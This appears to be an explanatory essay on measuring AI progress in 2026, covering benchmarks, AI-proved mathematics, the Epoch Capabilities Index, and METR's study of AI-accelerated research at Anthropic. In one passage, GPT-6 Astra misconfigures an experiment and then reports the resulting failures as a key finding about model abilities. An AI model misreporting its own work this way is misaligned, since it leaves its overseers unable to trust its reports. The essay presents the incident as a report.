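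Recent GDPval results mostly come from GDPval-AA, a version in which an AI judge compares models' answers with each other. Vellum, a software company, reports second-edition scores of 1853 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5. The scores work like chess ratings, so a 29-point lead means the judge should prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 54% of the time. In June, Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reported a score of 1932 for Fable 5 on the first edition, which used a different scale, so that score can't be compared directly with Fable 5.1's.

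GDPval began as a comparison between AI and professionals, but its best-known successor ranks models only against other models. Because that scale includes no humans, its ratings can show that AI is improving, but not how close it is to human performance.

AI judges can also be unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its pass rate for older models matched that of human judges. On newer models it was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.3%, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it to catch the fake bathroom picture, and an AI that is bad at using 3D software will be bad at judging work done in it.

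Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how GDPval chooses occupations. GDPval selects them by their share of the economy, but they argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few fields. They therefore built a test from eleven of these fields, including chip design, biology and recursive self-improvement. This seems the right approach for forecasting an intelligence explosion, because an AI could write perfect property listings without bringing one closer.

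### Famous conjectures

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the best-known open problem in mathematics. It implies that a simple estimate of the number of primes up to any number n has an error not much larger than the square root of n.

The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, a statement experts had already vetted. Several independently written checking programs then accepted the proof.

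It was the latest in a series of mathematical results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) traces the series back to May, when an OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of results at once.

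Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The result means that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a large matrix, a quantity that looks much like the easily computed determinant (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean.

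Some people regard these results as the strongest sign yet that superintelligence is near. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, so exams no longer separate the best models. Open problems have no known answers for a model to memorise, and generations of experts had failed to solve these. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

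Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, added that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. That matters because almost any achievement can look like a milestone afterwards. The proof also came sooner than expected. Williams reports that a panel of skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

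But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a program can cheaply check every step of a proof and the AI can try again as often as needed. People had also posed these questions long ago and agreed that they mattered. The results are therefore little evidence of whether AI can choose a good question, or make progress where the only test is a slow and expensive experiment. AI research falls somewhere in between. A program can quickly test whether code runs faster, but testing whether a new training method works on a large model may take weeks of computing.

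The proofs also don't show that AI can explain what it has found. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Shtetl-Optimized*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, on one of OpenAI's October papers, which solved a problem she had worked on for years. She found it too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objected that nobody could claim to understand the Riemann proof or take responsibility for it. This affects what other people can do with the result but is no reason to doubt it. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. In mathematics, AI is already producing results faster than people can absorb them, which is a small part of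 what Vinge predicted.

How much the AI did alone varied. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a *Quanta* report that the Riemann proof took months of work with an expert guiding Claude, whereas most of the October results came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore stronger evidence that AI can work independently, although the Riemann proof is more famous.

### Why the same models fail at easier work

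GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier but 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects. Researchers call this uneven profile a "jagged frontier". Part of the gap probably comes from training on tasks that a program can check, which is easy to arrange for proofs but hard for jewellery design. Trouble with visual software also explains part of it.

AI can also fail to identify faults in its own work, even on tasks that need no such software. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model read Auden's scholarship and built a website covering 35 works, which Mollick thought would have taken people months. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was childish. Fable fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed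 it out, but it had identified neither on its own.

Epoch AI found something similar when it tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet, but a manager would still have rejected or returned the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newest models also fell short of the standard.

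### Does the weakest skill set the date?

One view is that AI's weakest skill determines when a singularity can begin, however good its other skills become. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent choosing questions and judging results. If AI does the first part a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI does the first part instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so it can't be more than five times as fast until AI also takes over choosing questions and judging results.

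*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week just to read everything their agents wrote.

Others argue that skill at AI research alone is enough to start Good's loop. Once AI could do all AI research, it could work on its own remaining weaknesses. They pay more attention to tests such as KernelBench-Mega, in which models write the low-level code that runs AI on graphics chips. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, calls such tests a meaningful signal of how well AI systems can build themselves.

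The two views conflict less than they seem to. AI research is a chain of different tasks, so the weakest skill still matters, but only among the skills that the research needs. Most of the failures on the Remote Labor Index are therefore irrelevant to an intelligence explosion. They matter much more for a singularity in the economists' sense, because much of the economy consists of the kind of work the index tests, or of physical work that none of these tests covers.

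Some failures matter in both cases. An AI that mistakes a fault in its own setup for a discovery, as GPT-6 Astra did, would base its next experiments on that mistake unless a person or another AI caught it. But the AI judges tested so far have been too lenient with the newest models.

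## Is the overall pace of AI progress rising?

An intelligence explosion should speed up AI progress as a whole, not only in software or mathematics. Detecting this speedup requires a measure that covers many kinds of task and several years of models. No single benchmark (a standard test for AI) can cover both.

### Why single benchmarks fill up

According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that the test can no longer separate them. GPT-6 Astra saturated several tests at once. It scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and OpenAI reported scores of 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Even a much better model could hardly score higher on any of them.

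A test becomes less precise well before models reach a perfect score. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified model to estimate that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would determine an AI's general capability to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's index, while 95% would determine it only to within 4 points. Tests are also imprecise near the bottom of the scale. GPT-4 and much weaker models would all have scored near zero on a test hard enough for the models of late 2026, so the test could not have told them apart.

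### Joining many tests into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The theory gives the chance P that a model succeeds as:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, so P is the model's expected score.

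On a benchmark with slope a = 0.1 and difficulty b = 140, a model with capability θ = 150 should score σ(0.1 × (150 − 140)) = σ(1), or 73%. A model at 140 should score 50%, and one at 170 should score 95%.

Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two with the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, where models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, the slope is 0.08 and the same improvement takes about 35 points. WeirdML can therefore compare models over a much wider range of capability, but less precisely.

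Epoch AI's software estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, by looking for the values that best fit all the scores. It relies on models that have taken more than one test. If an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, a third model that took both shows how much harder the hard test is, which puts all three models on one scale.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every θ and every b would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gains can be compared with one another to see whether they are getting faster, but a model at 165 is not "10% more capable" than GPT-5. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon,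 so linear growth on the index can accompany exponential growth in the length of task AI can finish.

### Eight curves, four measures

Epoch AI first looked for a speed-up by fitting a line with a single bend to data up to December 2025. Its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* put the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. However, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledged that a real acceleration might be more gradual than a single bend allows.

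In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves. In the table, y is the measure of capability, t is time in years, and the other letters are numbers chosen to fit the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = A + Bt | stays constant |
| Two separate lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Line with at most one bend | the data decide whether and where it bends | changes once at most |
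| Log-augmented line | y = A + t(B + C ln t) | rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = A + Bt + Ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = A + B(t + T)^p, with p above 1 | rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = A + Be^(Ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = A + B/(T − t) | becomes infinite at time T |

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

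Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. Because METR's measure is on a log scale, a straight line means that the time horizon is growing exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its doubling time keeps shrinking.

A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For its own index, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction errors over the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one more observation each time, until it reached the end of the data. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

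Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration. Across these three, the separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving about two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the other rising curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The three measures are not fully independent, since FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style problems, count towards both the general index and the mathematics index. The curve that performed best also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because nobody fitting curves in June 2024 would have known to start a second line that September.

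Progress on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. If so, the acceleration elsewhere partly reflects what companies chose to train for. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which could also be too little to show a real acceleration.

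### Why the choice of curve matters

If progress followed a hyperbola, the index would become infinite on a definite date, like the rising curve in the simplified version of Good's argument. In the formula for test scores, infinite capability means scoring 100% on every benchmark, however hard, so progress would have to depart from the hyperbola before that date.

Over a few years, a gently rising hyperbola looks very much like a straight line. Take these two, with t in years since September 2024:

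Line: y = 137 + 14t

Hyperbola: y = 54 + 672/(8 − t)

The line is close to Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. The hyperbola is an invented example that stays within about a point of the line for two years.

| September of | Line | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 137 | 138 |
| 2025 | 151 | 150 |
| 2026 | 165 | 166 |
| 2027 | 179 | 188 |
| 2028 | 193 | 222 |
| 2030 | 221 | 390 |
| 2032 | 249 | infinite |

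The best models' scores in mid-2026 were uncertain by about three points either way, so nobody could have told these curves apart by September 2026. Two years later, the curves are 29 points apart. If 5 points still meant one doubling of the time horizon, AI following the hyperbola could finish tasks more than 50 times as long as AI following the line.

One more year of data would probably decide between these two, because the gap between them is nine points by September 2027. But a hyperbola that became infinite in 2060 would be much straighter and take far longer to distinguish from a line. The index can therefore provide evidence against a singularity in the next few years much sooner than against one in a few decades.

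Extrapolating in a straight line is also unreliable. In June 2024, Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models stood at about 131 and was rising by about 6 points a year. Extending it to June 2026 gives about 144 for the best model, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

### A jump or a faster pace?

A single large improvement can look like a lasting acceleration. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But when o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

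A bent line has no gap in it, so fitting one to data with a jump like this puts the bend before the jump. The reasoning line, extended backwards, crosses the other line in February 2024. This is probably why the earlier analysis dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before any reasoning models existed.

The pace stayed at about 14 points a year for nearly two years, so this was more than a one-time jump, after which the pace would have returned to 6. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but this index shows no slowdown so far either. It also showed little sign up to the summer of 2026 that the pace was still rising. Epoch AI describes the growth since September 2024 as linear.

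The same question came up in spring 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for its apparent lead on coding tasks:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute to train it. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times larger, and a company can't repeat such an increase every few months.
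- AI was learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that would make ever longer tasks easier.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers so productive that progress had sped up.

Only the last of these is recursive self-improvement, and Todd considered the first two most plausible. He suggested watching whether the next one or two big releases would also be above the trend on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above it in April and Claude Fable 5 was half a point above it in June, both well within the margin of error. The next two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, were about 2 points below the trend.

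It is also hard to tell a jump from a change of pace on Anthropic's own version of the index. METR estimated that progress on that version had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fit the data quite well.

### What one number hides

All three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, so Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. Companies can also train models specifically for well-known benchmarks, which would make the index overstate how capable those models are.

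Using a single score also assumes that models differ mainly in one general ability. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The software score is probably more relevant to concerns about AI that builds better AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that a single scale of difficulty can't account for benchmarks that are trivial for people but hard for AI, and it uses four abilities instead of one.

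Saturation is a problem here too. The formula predicts a score of exactly 100% only for an infinitely capable model, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. With a slope of 0.1, a score of 99% would put a model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% would put it 69 points above. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but the problem will grow as more benchmarks saturate.

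### The jump of autumn 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points more than the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released up to June, had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and about five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, wrote that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but cautioned that the score was "just one data point".

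These scores can move by a few points. Astra's was 166 in September and 169 in November. In between, Epoch AI changed its statistical method, which moved scores by only about one point on average, and the index also shifts whenever new test results come in. With the November score, Astra too was nearly four points above the trend, so there may be two data points above it.

A rival index ranked the same models differently. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra level with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Fable 5.1, which Epoch AI had ranked below Astra. By November, Fable 5.2 led both indexes. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra, but the two indexes use different scales, so a point on one is not equal to a point on the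 other.

Epoch AI's trend, rising 14 points a year, would not reach 174 until about April 2027. If several companies release models that score well above 174 before then, a lucky result or one unusually large training run will no longer be a good explanation for scores above the trend.

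## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Faster AI progress is evidence of recursive self-improvement only to the extent that AI causes it. AI's contribution is hard for outsiders to measure because AI companies hold most of the evidence and keep much of it secret. Estimates of AI's effect on technical work have ranged from making people 19% slower to 12 times faster. AI improved a great deal between those two estimates, but they also measure different things, and neither measures how fast AI is progressing.

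### Share, uplift and pace

People often confuse three quantities:

- The share of research tasks that AI does, such as the proportion of a company's code that it writes.
- Labour uplift, which is how many times more work researchers or engineers get done with AI than without it.
- The pace multiplier, which is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than in an earlier reference period.

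AI can write a large share of the code while speeding up research only a little, because the tasks it does not do take as long as before. If writing code took 30% of researchers' time and AI now does all of it instantly, they can do only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as much work.

The pace rises by even less, because research also needs compute for experiments. Economists often use a simple formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, for output that depends on two inputs. If labour and compute matter equally, each has an exponent of one half:

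pace = labour^½ × compute^½

All three quantities are multiples of their level in the reference period. If labour doubles and compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of only 2^½ ≈ 1.41. In the coding example, an uplift of 1.43 raises the pace by a factor of about 1.2. A company in that position could truthfully announce that AI writes all its code, that its researchers are 43% more productive or that its research is 20% faster.

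The formula can also be used to calculate how much labour a given pace requires. A pace of 1.7 requires 1.7² = 2.9 times the labour, and a pace of 2 requires four times. These figures depend heavily on the exponents, which nobody knows precisely. Doubling the pace would take 2.7 times the labour if labour's exponent were 0.7, but ten times if it were 0.3.

### Trials with programmers

The most direct way to measure AI's effect on speed is to give people tasks and decide at random when they may use AI. METR published such a trial in July 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

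One likely reason for the slowdown is that AI's code needed a lot of repair. When METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. The slowdown result is now out of date because the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but it still matters that skilled people misjudged even the direction of AI's effect on their own work.

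METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools. By early 2026, it had concluded that recent models did speed developers up, but it no longer trusted the method to measure by how much. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, while others held back tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Both remove the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the data showed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task had taken.

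The problem gets worse as AI improves, because a trial needs some people to work without AI, and fewer are willing to. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only programming, which is one part of AI research.

### What the companies' own staff report

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that proved unreliable in 2025. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The median answer for speed was 3 times. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably because people spend some of the time they save on tasks that were not worth doing before.

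The participants estimated that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025. Around the same time, METR's trial found that experienced developers were slower with AI. This is a reason to be suspicious of the participants' estimate of a factor of 2 for March 2026, though the two results don't contradict each other, because they came from different people doing different work. METR also found that its own staff gave lower answers.

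Anthropic has reported much higher figures. According to wunan, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, the document Anthropic published with one of its earlier models gave a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users, and a mean above 3x. wunan did not believe these figures, partly because of METR's trial. Anthropic staff later reported a 4x uplift from Claude Mythos Preview.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued its AI as much as having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. This is a much stronger claim than saying the AI is worth having four times as many staff, because a larger staff has to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. The essay describes a fourfold gain as very unlikely.

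Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated what the increase in code implies for research output. If output is proportional to the square root of code times the square root of researchers' other work, and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^½ = 2.83 times the output. Every model Kwa tried gave an uplift above 2.

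Others at METR disagree with Kwa. The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may write wordier code, and people may ask it for small tools they would not have bothered to write themselves. If the average line is now worth half as much, the effective increase in code is fourfold and the uplift falls to 2.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the source of this figure as informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

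### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR obtained those polls during the most thorough outside study of AI's effect on AI research so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not request or receive access to those models.

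Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are METR's estimates of how much faster the score has risen since October 2025:

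| Analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates METR's uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The wider range comes partly from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmarks' tasks varies, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

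METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores are the better guide.

The estimate has also risen as more data came in. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the document published with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more, and that a later one for a Haiku model gave about 1.7. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The internal models also make it much less plausible that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

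The result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that METR just found what it expected to find. Others who follow the subject closely were also surprised. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI's share of the 0.9 increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

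*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Hiring is harder to rule out, because one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

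The strongest rival explanation for the acceleration is a change in training methods. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This would also explain why the acceleration shrinks to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes other developers, some of whom had sped up earlier.

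METR partly agrees. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Yet METR's main estimate assumes a steady pace over that whole year. If the causes changed so much while the pace stayed about the same, AI's contribution must have grown roughly as fast as the other factors faded. That could happen if a new training method brought large gains at first and smaller ones later. Or the pace may have kept rising, but the scores are too few and too noisy to show it. The published data cannot distinguish these possibilities from nostalgebraist's explanation, in which AI contributed little.

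### What Anthropic removed

METR had evidence that might settle the question, but readers cannot see it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

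The redacted material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, intermediate measures of progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and the reasons behind the 80% guess. Outsiders can redraw the chart of benchmark scores and argue about the trend, as several have, but they can't check METR's explanation of what caused it. METR acknowledged that this was far from ideal.

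The hidden evidence may not be conclusive either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Even after seeing all of it, the team did not all agree.

Anthropic also controlled what METR could look into. It could decline individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It also admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but METR's independence matters more here because others can't check the study.

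Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

### The factor of two

A pace of 2 is part of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models. The threshold is for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version. Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI doing research rather than more compute or other inputs.

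OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 set its highest threshold for self-improvement much further away. One way to reach it was to develop new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent improvements took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

Anthropic had already assessed itself in its February risk report, but METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered very weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the chance that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it by itself.

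Anthropic said in its August report that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company believed that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

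METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

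In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks the company had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned IPO that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

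The available numbers don't settle this. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, and the answer also depends on how two terms are defined. The first is the baseline rate of progress. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. If the right baseline is 20% higher, the estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.6.

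The other question is how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If AI must double the pace by itself, a total speedup of 1.9 times with 80% due to AI counts as only 1.7. The policy as Cotra describes it seems less strict, since it only requires that AI be a plausible cause and that the company expect a doubling. On that reading, Cotra's view is reasonable. Either way, a company at 1.9 is in much the same position as one at 2.1, so treating the threshold as a sharp line makes little sense.

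### How much labour would that take?

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. The simple formula gives an uplift of 4 for a doubled pace of progress, but it assumes that all progress comes from research. Some progress comes from training models with more compute, which grows at a rate that doesn't depend on how clever the researchers are, so the uplift would have to be higher than 4.

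If research supplied half of the earlier progress and training compute the other half, the research half would have to go three times as fast to double the total (½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2). If research supplied two-thirds, it would have to go 2.5 times as fast. This matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Squaring the figure gives the labour uplift:

| Pace multiplier due to AI | Uplift needed if research drove all earlier progress | If it drove two-thirds | If it drove half |
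|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

The size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain, so Cotra widens the range for research to 2 to 3 times, which gives an uplift of 4 to 9. She then raises the uplift to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and after several months at the higher pace it takes more labour to maintain it.

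An uplift of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in their polls, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But the agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the table's values range from 1.7 to 25 across the speeds that METR would not find surprising, so many other poll results would also have matched a value in it. The polls were also about the newest internal model, whose help would mostly affect models that did not exist yet.

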